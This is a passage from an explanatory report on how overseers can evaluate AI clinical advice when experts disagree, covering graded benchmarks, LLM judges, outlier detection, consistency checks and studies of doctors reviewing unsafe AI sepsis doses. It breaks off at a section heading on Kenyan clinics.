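NOHARM is useful for showing that a system avoids advice that specialists consider dangerous, but it is little help in judging advice that is better than current practice. A treatment that none of the eight AI models suggested has no rating, so a system gets no credit for recommending it. If all three physicians wrongly believe that a new treatment is dangerous, recommending it counts as a severe harm.

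### Keeping the spread of opinion

An overseer can keep all the graders' opinions instead of reducing them to one verdict. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this, developed at Google and tested on photographs of skin conditions. The dermatologists who labelled the photographs each gave a short ranked list of possible diagnoses. Researchers had previously merged these lists by a fixed formula and treated the top diagnosis as correct.

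Stutz and colleagues distinguish two reasons for doubting that answer. *Annotation uncertainty* comes from the labelling, since dermatologists make mistakes and an overseer can only ask a few of them. *Inherent uncertainty* comes from the photograph, which may not contain enough information for anyone to identify the condition. More or better-trained dermatologists can reduce annotation uncertainty but not inherent uncertainty.

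Their method replaces the single correct answer with a probability distribution over answers. Suppose two dermatologists diagnose eczema, a third diagnoses psoriasis, and no other condition is plausible. A majority vote would record eczema as if it were certain. In a simple version of the new method:

1. A computer considers the ways in which opinion might be divided if the overseer could ask a very large number of dermatologists. It gives more weight to divisions that would make the three actual answers likely.
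2. It draws thousands of these divisions at random and notes which diagnosis comes out ahead in each. If it starts with no preference between the two, eczema wins 69% of the draws.
3. An AI system that answers "eczema" gets 0.69 of a mark, and one that answers "psoriasis" gets 0.31.

The *uncertainty-adjusted accuracy* is the average mark over all the photographs. The *annotation certainty* of a photograph is the share of draws won by its leading diagnosis, here 69%. A low share means the answer for that photograph is uncertain.

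The result depends on how far the overseer trusts the dermatologists. If each opinion in the example counts as five, eczema wins 89% of the draws. Stutz and colleagues don't claim to know the right level of trust, so they vary it and report how the scores change. The correct answer was uncertain for a large share of the skin photographs, and the old method severely overestimated how well the AI models performed. Changing the level of trust moved the scores by several percentage points, enough to affect which model looked best.

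The method assumes that the dermatologists' errors are independent, which is doubtful if they trained together. It also can't reliably distinguish an ambiguous photograph from a clear one that someone misread, because it uses only the dermatologists' answers.

*The problem with the ‘truth’* makes a similar case for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the womb's lining grows elsewhere in the body. Scans, surgery and tissue samples often lead to different conclusions. The paper argues that if three radiologists read the same sign differently, the label should record the spread of their views, which a forced consensus would hide.

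An overseer still has to decide which opinions to keep. A distribution over preferred treatments gives little or no credit to an unusual recommendation, because few or no experts chose it. A distribution over harm ratings avoids this problem, because experts can rate a treatment they would never have thought of. If the ratings are 1, 1 and 8, the overseer can record that two of three physicians expect severe harm and one thinks the treatment is needed. Under NOHARM's unanimity rule, these ratings would become a moderate harm at most, and the score would not show that the physicians disagreed.

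### Comparing the AI with experts who disagree

An AI system's score of 69% may be excellent if the best dermatologist would score 70%. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that, where the correct answers are highly uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who answers at random. For example, if doctors are evenly split between two treatments, a doctor will match a randomly chosen colleague half the time, and so will a coin flip. An overseer who averages such cases with easy ones can't tell whether a low score reflects a poor system or a hard test, so it is better to score the two kinds of case separately.

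Another solution is to check whether the AI agrees with experts as closely as they agree with each other. With three experts, the overseer sets one aside, builds the reference standard from the other two, and scores both the AI and the excluded expert against it. Repeating this for each expert gives the AI a human score to match.

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses this design with photographs that patients took themselves. Three dermatologists had reviewed 716 cases in the public collection, and all three considered the images clear enough to judge in 318 of them. The researchers could use only 78 of these, because the published data didn't always make clear which dermatologist had given which diagnosis. The 78 cases had more possible diagnoses and weaker consensus than the 240 excluded. This selection therefore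 made the cases more contested, whereas NOHARM's probably made its cases less so. An overseer should check how the included cases differ from the excluded ones before comparing an AI with experts.

NOHARM's automatic grader is a set of language models that pick out the actions in a written plan, match them to the rated list, and check the matches. The grader classifies each action on the list as fully, partly or not addressed by the plan. Wu and colleagues compared it with three physicians on 1,410 of these classifications and found that it agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Its average kappa with the physicians was 0.804, and their average kappa with one another was 0.784. Results were similar when either of two other models did the checking (0.816 and 0.801).

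A machine can agree with physicians more closely than they agree with each other if it makes fewer mistakes than they do. Suppose two physicians are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree 82% of the time. A perfect grader would agree with each of them 90% of the time, and a grader that agreed with each of them 82% of the time would be about as accurate as they are. So the figures for NOHARM are good evidence that the grader can replace a physician for reading plans.

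These results don't show that the grader can judge harm, because the physicians' ratings already determine which treatments count as dangerous. If the physicians were wrong about a treatment, a grader that matched plans to their ratings perfectly would repeat the mistake every time. The example also assumed independent errors. If the grader and the physicians overlook the same kind of vague wording, their agreement will be high even though they are all wrong. An average over 1,410 decisions could also hide poor performance on the few that involve severe harm.

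The comparison is less informative when the experts agree less with each other. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues agreed so little about boundaries that an AI grader could match their level of agreement with scores that had almost nothing to do with the replies. A system can also score worse in the comparison because it gives better advice than the experts do.

Agreement between AI systems is not a substitute for a check by a human expert. In *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, a study of nail disorders, agreement on correct answers was 0.51 among dermatologists and 0.63 among AI tools, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Between the dermatologists and the AI tools, it was −0.08. The two groups seem to have been right about different cases, although the plausible range for the last figure runs from −0.58 to 0.43. If the pattern is real,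 a second AI tool would often have missed the first one's mistakes, and a dermatologist would have been a more useful check.

### Automated judges that follow experts' standards

Physicians can't read thousands of new plans every time a developer releases a model, so researchers increasingly use language models as judges. These judges can match plans to a list fairly easily, but scoring the quality or danger of an answer directly is harder. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 models as judges and found that their ratings of the same answer changed from one run to the next. The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale, which made good answers hard to tell from mediocre ones.

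Taking the median of several judges' scores limits the influence of one judge with unusual standards, but it can't correct an error that most of the judges share. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five language models score 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm and took the median score for each. The models had very different standards. One scored social harms such as stereotyping at about twice the jury's average, and another scored factual errors at 0.4 times the average. One of the five had also written the answers. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa chose the weights for the seven harms themselves and recommend that medical ethicists and clinicians check them.

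Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, started with experts instead. Their organisation, Forum AI, builds automated judges for subjects where expertise is scarce, and first tested its approach on AI answers about the news. The team interviewed senior experts about how they assess an answer and turned their reasoning into written standards. Other experts applied the standards to sample answers, and the team adjusted the judge until its verdicts matched the experts' as closely as possible. For the final test, two experts labelled new items independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements.

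| Judgement | Agreement between the two experts (alpha) | Judge against the settled answer (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The judge's F1 scores and the experts' alpha scores aren't directly comparable, so the rows don't show that the judge beat the experts on three of the four. Alpha corrects for agreement by chance, but F1 doesn't. The experts were also compared with each other, while the judge was compared with a settled answer.

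The team also had two AI coding agents write their own standards for source quality without expert labels. The expert-guided judge reached a kappa of 0.79 with the experts at spotting problematic sources, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents' versions. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that a capable model can't make up for missing expert guidance. But the agents had never seen the experts' definition of a problematic source, so the result mainly shows that they couldn't guess it. Even the expert-guided judge had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts when scoring the sourcing of whole answers.

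The main weakness for an overseer in a contested field is how the team handles disagreement. If experts applying a standard disagree too much, the team rewrites the standard. If they still disagree for good reasons, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. This gives the judge a clear target, but it also trains the judge to treat contested cases as having one answer. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to label ambiguous cases as ambiguous in future. They also concede that consensus isn't truth, and that another panel of equally qualified experts might have set a different target.

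In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose letting reviewers select every verdict they consider reasonable, and asking the AI judge to do the same. Normally a reviewer has to pick one verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Suppose a physician and an AI judge both rate either verdict on a dose as defensible. If the physician tends to choose "unsafe" in such cases and the judge tends to choose "safe", they will seem to disagree although their assessments are the same.

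They tested the idea with five commercial models that judged whether online comments were toxic. The model the usual method ranked best performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. Judging toxic comments is very different from judging drug doses, but an overseer could easily try their method on a sample of AI recommendations. If many physicians select both "safe" and "unsafe" for a recommendation, the automated judge shouldn't be used to make the final decision on it.

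## Warning signs that need no right answer

An AI system can score well over thousands of cases and still give dangerous advice about one patient. An overseer who doesn't know the best treatment can still check a single recommendation for two warning signs. One is that the advice is far from what experts do for similar patients. The other is that the AI gives different advice when someone asks the same question again.

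### Learning what doctors usually do

Outlier detection means searching data for unusual items, as banks do to find stolen cards. In hospital records, a simple search would mostly find unusual patients, such as people with rare diseases. The University of Pittsburgh's *Outlier-based clinical monitoring and alerting* describes a project to find unusual decisions instead, using *conditional* outlier detection, which compares each patient's care with the care of similar patients.

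Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, built such a system from the records of heart surgery patients.

1. The researchers divided each record at 8 a.m. every day and summarised the patient's state at that time, including test results, trends, drugs and procedures.
2. For each of 335 laboratory tests and 407 drugs, they trained a model to estimate how likely doctors were to order it over the next 24 hours for a patient in that state. They kept only the models that predicted reasonably well.
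3. They compared the prediction with what the doctors did:

anomaly score = 1 − probability of the action, given the patient's state

4. They recalculated the score the next morning and kept the lower of the two. If new results made a strange decision look sensible, it no longer raised an alert.

Suppose doctors give heparin, which prevents blood clots, to 95% of patients in a certain clinical state. Withholding it has a probability of 5%, so withholding it scores 0.95. If doctors are evenly split, giving and withholding heparin both score 0.5, and neither stands out. The score allows for disagreement without anyone having to say who is right.

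The Pittsburgh system checked doctors' decisions, but an overseer could score an AI's recommendation in the same way before anyone follows it.

### How often the alerts were useful

Fifteen physicians reviewed 222 of the system's alerts, with three assessing each one. The researchers counted an alert as correct if at least two of the three found it useful.

| Type of alert | Correct, all alerts | Correct, strongest outliers (score 0.8 or higher) |
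|---|---|---|
| Test not ordered | 66% of 101 | 73% of 70 |
| Drug continued unexpectedly | 49% of 66 | 53% of 19 |
| Drug not given | 40% of 55 | 50% of 10 |
| All | 55% of 222 | 66% of 99 |

Among the weakest outliers, only 25% of alerts were correct. More unusual decisions were more likely to deserve an alert, but the relationship was loose. A correct alert had a higher score than an incorrect one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the increase came from the mix of alerts, because missing tests made up 70 of the 99 strongest alerts but only 31 of the other 123, and reviewers generally found alerts about tests more useful.

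These figures don't measure how many unusual decisions were unsafe, because a reminder can be useful even if the patient was in little danger. The reviewers also disagreed with one another, with pairwise kappas from 0.18 to 0.60.

One correct alert concerned a patient who took a thyroid hormone and had stayed in hospital longer than planned. The original order covered one week, and nobody had renewed it. In one incorrect alert, the system recommended heparin for a patient who was having another operation because of bleeding. The doctors had recorded the bleeding only in their written notes, which the system couldn't read. Other incorrect alerts arose because a doctor had chosen a less common but legitimate alternative.

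A doctor who departs from usual practice may know something that isn't in the data. An AI system that uses the same data as the outlier detector has no such extra information, so its unusual advice may deserve more suspicion than a doctor's. But it could still have learned a better treatment from the data.

The Pittsburgh group later tested the approach on 24,658 intensive care cases. Eighteen clinicians reviewed 240 alerts, and the share they judged correct ranged from 44% to 71% overall, 31% to 61% for drugs, and 44% to 75% for laboratory tests. The drug range is more relevant to someone overseeing treatment advice.

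*Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, a short paper from the same group, reports a similar result for missing orders, with 52% of alerts correct. The researchers limited alerts about each action to 5% of the rate at which doctors normally took it, but still expected 0.55 to 0.95 alerts per patient per day, or 11 to 19 a day in a unit with 20 patients.

The US National Institutes of Health funded the Pittsburgh research and also supports a randomised trial of live alerts, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Real-time NOMA Evaluation*. The trial began in June 2025. Under the plan listed by Syfrah (2025), study clinicians review about 30 alerts per unit each day and reveal about five to the doctors treating the patients. The trial mainly tests whether those doctors act more often on alerts they see than on alerts that stay hidden. If they do, that would show that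 alerts change care, but not that patients benefit.

### Prescriptions that stand out

MedAware is a commercial system that flags unusual prescriptions. In *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, Schiff, Volk and colleagues (2017) ran it on the records of 747,985 patients and got 15,693 alerts. The review *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* reports that 96 of 126 alerts, or 76%, were clinically valid. But a quarter of these had little clinical value, which leaves 72 of 126, or 57%, close to the 55% in the Pittsburgh heart surgery study.

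In *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2020), researchers judged 80% of sampled MedAware alerts valid. The hospitals' existing rule-based software would have missed 68% of all the alerts. So outlier detection, unlike the hazard rules for sepsis, can find problems that nobody has written a rule for. The study's index entry lists support from a funder other than the US government, but the abstract doesn't name it. An overseer should find out whether the vendor paid for a study before relying on its figures.

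An alert that is useful in one hospital may not be useful in another. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* describes a prescription checker. Reviewers found 86% of its alerts useful at the hospital where the team first validated it, but only 26.5% at a second hospital, although 78% of the alerts there were clinically relevant.

Researchers know much less about the errors that outlier detectors miss. *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that the precision of these detectors often exceeded 75%, but that researchers had not systematically measured recall. One detector of unusual drug orders had a published recall of 26%, so it missed about three-quarters of the orders it was meant to find.

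An unusual recommendation is therefore worth checking, but being unusual isn't enough reason to reject it. Roughly half of the alerts in these studies were worth a doctor's attention, and many of the others concerned defensible care. The share worth attention could be much lower for an AI system that rarely gives unsafe advice.

### How far is too far?

The anomaly score works well for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to give heparin. It is harder to use for doses, because any exact dose is rare if the overseer divides the range finely enough. A simpler method for doses is to ask several doctors what they would give and measure how far the AI's dose is from theirs.

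Suppose five doctors independently choose noradrenaline doses of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.35 micrograms per kilogram per minute for the same patient. Across the ten possible pairs of doctors, the doses differ by 0.11 on average. The overseer can compare this with the average difference between the AI's dose and each doctor's.

| AI's dose | Average distance from the doctors | Distance divided by the doctors' average gap |
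|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 6.4 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.8 |

A dose of 0.30 is about as far from the doctors' doses as those doses are from one another. The doctor who chose 0.35 differs more from the other four, by 0.19 on average. It would be hard to justify blocking the AI's dose of 0.30 as unusual while letting that doctor prescribe. A dose of 0.90 differs from the doctors' doses by more than six times the usual gap between them, so someone should review it before a nurse gives it.

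The same dose can be ordinary for one patient and unusual for another, depending on how closely the doctors agree. If the doctors had chosen 0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.21, the average gap between their doses would have been 0.014, and a dose of 0.30 would have been, on average, more than seven times that far from theirs.

The last row of the table shows a serious weakness. Giving no noradrenaline appears only slightly unusual, yet it could be the most dangerous of the three options for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing. Doses can't go below zero, so a dose that is far too low is never very far from a group of low doses. An overseer should treat stopping or withholding a drug as a separate yes-or-no decision, and keep a hazard rule for untreated low blood pressure.

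Five doctors are also too few for a precise threshold. Without the doctor who chose 0.35, the average gap falls to 0.06, and the dose of 0.30 is 2.4 times that distance from the others. The overseer could base the threshold on many past cases and use the five doctors only to locate the normal range for this patient. But if every patient needed five doctors' opinions, the AI would save little work, so this method suits doubtful recommendations and sampled cases. Past records take less work to use, but they include few rare doses, so they provide little evidence about whether those doses work.

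### Matching experts is not the same as being safe

Even if distance from experts is a warning sign, a high rate of agreement with them does not prove that advice is safe, as studies of AI advice on cancer show.

IBM sold Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it. In Bengaluru, India, its recommendations matched those of a hospital's tumour board, a panel of specialists who plan treatment together, in 93% of breast cancer cases. In Incheon, South Korea, they matched doctors' choices in about 49% of colon cancer cases. In a study in China, they matched in just over 80% of breast cancer cases but only 12% of stomach cancer cases.

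We can't conclude from these rates that Watson was safer in Bengaluru than in China. The patients had different cancers, and Chinese and American doctors tend to use different drugs for stomach cancer. The Bengaluru study also counted a match even when Watson listed the board's choice only "for consideration". A low rate could mean that Watson was wrong, that local doctors were wrong, or that both were following reasonable local practice.

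A high rate of agreement with experts can also hide dangerous advice. In 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe recommendations by Watson. In one test case, Watson had suggested giving a patient with severe bleeding a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. A system could make such a recommendation in one case out of 100 and still match experts in the other 99.

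*Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* (Asoglu, Kose and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5's plans with those of a Turkish tumour board for 242 gynaecological cancers. Two oncologists scored the plans from 1 (completely inappropriate) to 5 (completely appropriate) without knowing which came from the AI. The researchers converted the averages to a scale with a maximum of 100.

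| | Tumour board's score | ChatGPT-5's score | Kappa between board and ChatGPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologist 1 | 93.8 | 89.4 | 0.258 |
| Oncologist 2 | 93.4 | 89.7 | 0.334 |

The AI appears to have often chosen different treatments from the board, and the oncologists seem to have thought those treatments were nearly as good. But the two oncologists have different kappas, which is odd because whether two plans recommend the same treatment shouldn't depend on who scores them. The researchers may have calculated kappa from the scores, in which case it measures whether the board and the AI did well on the same cases. Two identical sets of treatments would then have received identical scores, but a low kappa wouldn't show how often the treatments differed.

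The quality scores are easier to interpret. ChatGPT-5 scored about four points below the board, or a fifth of a point on the original scale. Its scores were close together, so only a handful of the 242 plans can have scored very badly. But it did worse on cases involving new drugs or genetic testing, and sometimes failed to recommend a test for inherited cancer risk.

Asoglu and colleagues also describe a study of pancreatic cancer in which a language model's decisions were 78.6% accurate overall, but the model identified none of the patients who should have had chemotherapy before surgery. An overseer who looked only at the overall figure would have missed this, so it is worth calculating agreement separately for each important decision.

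*Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an AI system's errors in pneumonia treatment were dangerous. The system combined a language model with similar past cases, a guideline and rules written by clinicians. Respiratory physicians reviewed 45 of its errors and classified 43 as safe but suboptimal and two as potentially unsafe. In both potentially unsafe cases, the system gave too little weight to the patient's liver or kidney function.

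An "error" here seems to mean a recommendation that differed from a reference treatment two experienced physicians chose. If a hospital had blocked all 45 of these recommendations, it would have stopped two potentially unsafe ones and 43 safe ones. Some of the 43 might have been as good as the reference treatment, since Zhang and colleagues say the reference isn't an absolute gold standard.

The result is encouraging, but the sample is small, and it is unclear how the researchers selected the 45 cases. If they were typical, the true share of unsafe errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 15%. The review also wouldn't catch dangerous recommendations that matched the reference. For example, the researchers lacked reliable data on body weight, so neither the physicians' doses nor the AI's could be fully adjusted for it.

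### Asking the AI again

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different advice. An overseer can ask it several times in separate sessions and compare the answers without needing an expert opinion.

*Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) tested six AI systems on four decisions on which doctors are known to differ, asking each system each question five times. One decision was whether to restart a blood thinner before sending a patient home after a bleeding ulcer. The patient had a high risk of stroke without the drug and a risk of more bleeding with it.

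All five answers agreed in 12 of the 24 combinations of system and question. One answer differed in another six, and the answers split three to two in the remaining six. Three of the systems usually recommended restarting the blood thinner and three usually recommended waiting, so asking a different system could also reverse the advice.

The researchers used models from early 2025, but newer ones can also be inconsistent. Asoglu and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5 each of their cancer cases three times on the same day, and its core recommendations were the same all three times in only 37% of cases. This figure isn't directly comparable with Landon's results on yes-or-no questions, because full cancer plans can differ in many more ways.

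An overseer should interpret a change of advice carefully, because a system may switch between two options that are about equally good without putting the patient at risk, much as a doctor might. Landon and colleagues deliberately chose questions with more than one defensible answer. Even so, if the AI switches, the overseer shouldn't treat any single answer as its settled view.

Reading the different answers is more useful than counting them. Suppose that over five sessions an AI recommends noradrenaline doses of 0.25, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.35 for one patient, and 0.10, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.90 for another. The most common answer is 0.30 for both patients, but one of the second patient's five sessions produced a dose that might be dangerous. The overseer should find out what led to that dose, even if the AI's current recommendation is 0.30.

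Asking the same question five times can easily miss a contradictory answer. If a system gives one answer 80% of the time and the opposite answer 20% of the time, five answers will all agree about a third of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that appears 10% of the time, the overseer would have to ask 29 times. That is practical with software, but somebody has to decide which differences between the answers matter.

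### Why a stable answer can be wrong

Asking again can reveal random errors, but a system that has learned something false may repeat it every time. In Landon's study, one patient was recovering from pneumonia and wanted to go home, but his creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, had risen by 0.25 milligrams per decilitre in a day, from 1.6 to 1.85. In all five sessions, Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended keeping him in hospital, and it consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury. The usual definition requires a rise of at least 0.3 within 48 hours, or to at least 1.5 times the patient's baseline within a week.

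Keeping the patient for another day wasn't necessarily unsafe, and two other systems usually recommended it too. But Gemini's reasoning contained an error that anyone could check, and repeating the question would never have exposed it. An overseer therefore also needs to check the facts and definitions behind stable advice.

A confident and consistent answer can still leave out one of the main considerations. OpenEvidence, a system designed for medical questions, was the most consistent of the six, giving the same recommendation in all five sessions for every case. But in the blood thinner case, it was the only system that didn't mention the patient's risk of stroke.

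Developers can also make a system more consistent without making it better. Many language models have a setting that reduces or removes the randomness in their answers. A system that recommends doses from a fixed table always gives the same answer to the same input. The overseer learns nothing about such a system by repeating the question, and so has to change it.

### Checking whether the answers fit together

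In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed a way to test AI systems that may be better than any human judge, which is to look for sets of answers that can't all be right. When they gave a superhuman chess engine positions that were equivalent under the rules of chess, it sometimes gave them opposite evaluations. Anyone could see that at least one evaluation was wrong without knowing the true value of the position.

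The researchers found similar problems with other questions. GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would get worse over time, which is impossible for a record. A model making bail decisions sometimes granted bail only after the researchers had added a serious crime to the defendant's history. People might disagree about whether a defendant deserved bail, but few would think an extra crime should count in the defendant's favour.

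An overseer could design similar checks for sepsis doses:

- **Reword the case.** Putting the same facts in a different order shouldn't change the dose.
- **Change one fact.** If the patient's blood pressure were lower and everything else were the same, the recommended vasopressor dose shouldn't fall.
- **Compare a plan with later advice.** If the AI says to raise the dose should blood pressure stay low for an hour, it should recommend doing so when given exactly that situation.

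Experts who disagree on a dose may still agree that these checks are reasonable. But they should approve each one beforehand, because medicine has fewer exact rules than chess. New information can justify a change of plan, and facts about a real patient rarely change one at a time.

A failed check shows that at least one answer or the rule is wrong, but it doesn't show which. The original recommendation might have been fine and the answer to the altered case wrong. Passing the checks is weaker evidence. A system that recommended a vasopressor dose of 0.90 for every patient would pass the first two, since its dose would never change.

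### Using both signs

An overseer can decide what to do with a recommendation by considering its distance from experts and its consistency together.

| | The AI repeats the advice and passes the checks | The AI changes the advice or fails a check |
|---|---|---|
| **Close to what experts do** | Check it against the hazard rules, because the experts and the AI may share a mistake. | Read all the answers. If every one is acceptable, the choice may simply be close. If any is dangerous, find out why before using the advice. |
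| **Far from what experts do** | Ask a reviewer to examine the reasons and the underlying facts. This could be a persistent error or a real improvement. | Don't act on it without a separate reason to think it is right. |

Unusual but consistent advice is the hardest to judge, because an AI would keep giving the same advice whether it had found a better treatment or was misreading the patient's records in the same way every time.

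## What human reviewers do with safe and unsafe advice

When an AI system keeps giving the same unusual advice, the doctor treating the patient usually has to decide whether to follow it. The most detailed evidence on how well doctors do this comes from the Imperial College simulation by Festor and colleagues.

### The Imperial simulation

The 38 intensive care doctors each saw six sepsis patients, for a total of 228 trials. They wrote down their own doses and then saw the AI's recommendation. They could revise their doses or ask for a senior colleague's opinion before saying whether they would stop the AI's doses.

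The researchers invented both the AI system and its recommendations. They told the doctors that the system had done well on past patients' records but that nobody had evaluated it on new patients. Of the recommendations, 152 were safe and 76 were unsafe, meaning they included an extreme overdose or underdose of at least one drug.

| What the doctors did | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
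| Stopped it | 29% | 83% |
| Asked for a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Did at least one of these | 36–65% | 92% |

The paper's abstract compares the 92% with the 29%, but only the 92% includes doctors who asked for help and did nothing more. The comparison therefore makes the doctors look better at telling unsafe advice from safe advice than they were. The table's figure for safe advice is calculated from the other two figures, and it is a range because the doctors who asked for help may or may not have been the ones who stopped the dose. The 92% also depends on the assumption that the senior colleague would have rejected the unsafe dose.

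Junior doctors, with less than five years in intensive care, asked for another opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors. As a result, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations, about the same as the seniors' 91%. A hospital that gives such a system to junior doctors at night therefore needs a senior doctor available by phone.

For one unsafe recommendation per doctor, a researcher playing the bedside nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and allowed an unsafe dose.

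Festor and colleagues accept that what counts as "unsafe" in sepsis is open to dispute. They chose doses that most clinicians would consider inappropriate, so the 83% measures how often doctors recognised a danger that their colleagues also recognised. The experiment couldn't test whether doctors would approve a dose that looks dangerous but is better than usual care, because nobody could have identified such a dose to include.

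Extreme doses also make unsafe advice easier to spot. If most doctors would give between 0.10 and 0.35 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute, a recommendation of 0.90 stands out. A recommendation of 0.40 might endanger a patient with a weak heart, but a colleague could plausibly have prescribed it. To catch it, the reviewer has to connect the dose with the patient's heart condition. The researchers say their definition could lead them to overestimate how often doctors stop unsafe advice.

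The setting probably helped too. The doctors had no time pressure, a third of the advice was unsafe, and someone asked them every time whether they would stop it.

### What the doctors looked at

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports that their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself, and the doctors didn't look significantly more at the explanations beside it. Festor and colleagues found that they didn't return to the patient's chart or monitor more often either.

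The doctors may not have needed to look back at the chart, because they had just examined the patient and chosen their own dose, and an extreme recommendation can look wrong without further investigation. Not looking back would be more worrying if the error were less obvious.

The screen showed four explanations at once, including the facts that had most influenced the recommendation and the predicted effect on the risk of death. But for each patient, the researchers used the same explanations with the safe and the unsafe dose, so even a doctor who studied them closely would have found little to distinguish the two. The sample was also too small to rule out a real difference in attention. The study is therefore weak evidence that a good explanation wouldn't help.

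The study gives a reason to distrust doctors' opinions of explanations. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their ratings for each type of explanation were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

### Most stops would be false alarms

In practice, unsafe advice should be much rarer than one recommendation in three. Suppose it is 2%, which is about how often the original AI Clinician broke the four hazard rules for sepsis. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 20 would be unsafe and 980 safe. If doctors stopped each kind at the rate they did in the simulation, they would stop about 17 unsafe recommendations and 284 safe ones, so only about one stop in 18 would catch unsafe advice.

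| Share of advice that is unsafe | Unsafe advice stopped, per 1,000 | Safe advice stopped, per 1,000 | Share of stops that catch unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, as in the simulation | 277 | 193 | 59% |
| 10% | 83 | 261 | 24% |
| 2% | 17 | 284 | 6% |
| 0.5% | 4 | 289 | 1% |

Doctors in the simulation stopped 29% of safe recommendations. If 2% of advice were unsafe, they would have to stop fewer than 2% of safe recommendations for half of their stops to be correct.

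Stopping safe advice usually does little immediate harm, because the patient gets the doctor's own dose instead. But if the AI's doses are better on average, stopping 29% of the safe ones loses a good part of the benefit. The loss is greater if doctors mostly stop the safe advice that differs most from their own plans, since any large improvement would come from that advice.

Doctors might stop safe and unsafe advice at different rates when unsafe advice is rare than when it is common. A doctor who has approved 200 sensible recommendations in a row may check the next one less carefully, and so stop less advice, whether safe or unsafe. An overseer can test this in simulation by giving doctors a long run of safe advice before an unsafe dose.

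### How far advice moves a dose

A doctor can stop an AI's dose and still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured this with a formula:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (AI's dose − initial dose)

An influence of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it in full. Suppose a doctor plans to give 0.20 micrograms of noradrenaline, the AI recommends 0.60, and the doctor settles on 0.30. The influence is (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20), or 0.25. The doctor rejected the AI's dose but still increased their own by half. If the AI had recommended 0.24 instead, the same influence would have moved the dose only to 0.21.

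The doctors changed at least one dose in 46% of trials, and the influence of safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly. The average change in noradrenaline was 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, but the average change in fluid was 40 millilitres an hour after unsafe advice and 80 after safe advice. Somewhat reassuringly, the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for a second opinion.

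The formula is undefined when the AI recommends exactly the doctor's initial dose, and it can give absurd results when the two doses are very close. It also can't show whether the change was an improvement. An overseer should also record the doses and check whether the final one breaks a hazard rule.

An earlier study by the same group suggests that explanations add little to this influence. Nagendran and colleagues had 86 intensive care doctors each prescribe for 16 sepsis cases on a computer. For some cases, the doctors saw only the patient's details. For others, they also saw the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's doses alone, or an AI's doses with a list of the facts that had most influenced them.

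| Information added | Average difference in fluid (ml an hour) | Average difference in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

These differences are relative to what doctors prescribed for the same patients without added information. They don't show that doctors trust an AI more than they trust their colleagues, because the AI and the colleagues recommended different doses.

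Some doctors said that the facts listed in the explanations made no physiological sense. This is a particular problem for unusual advice. An AI might find a better dose by using a pattern doctors have never noticed. An accurate explanation would describe that pattern, and doctors would probably find it implausible.

### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

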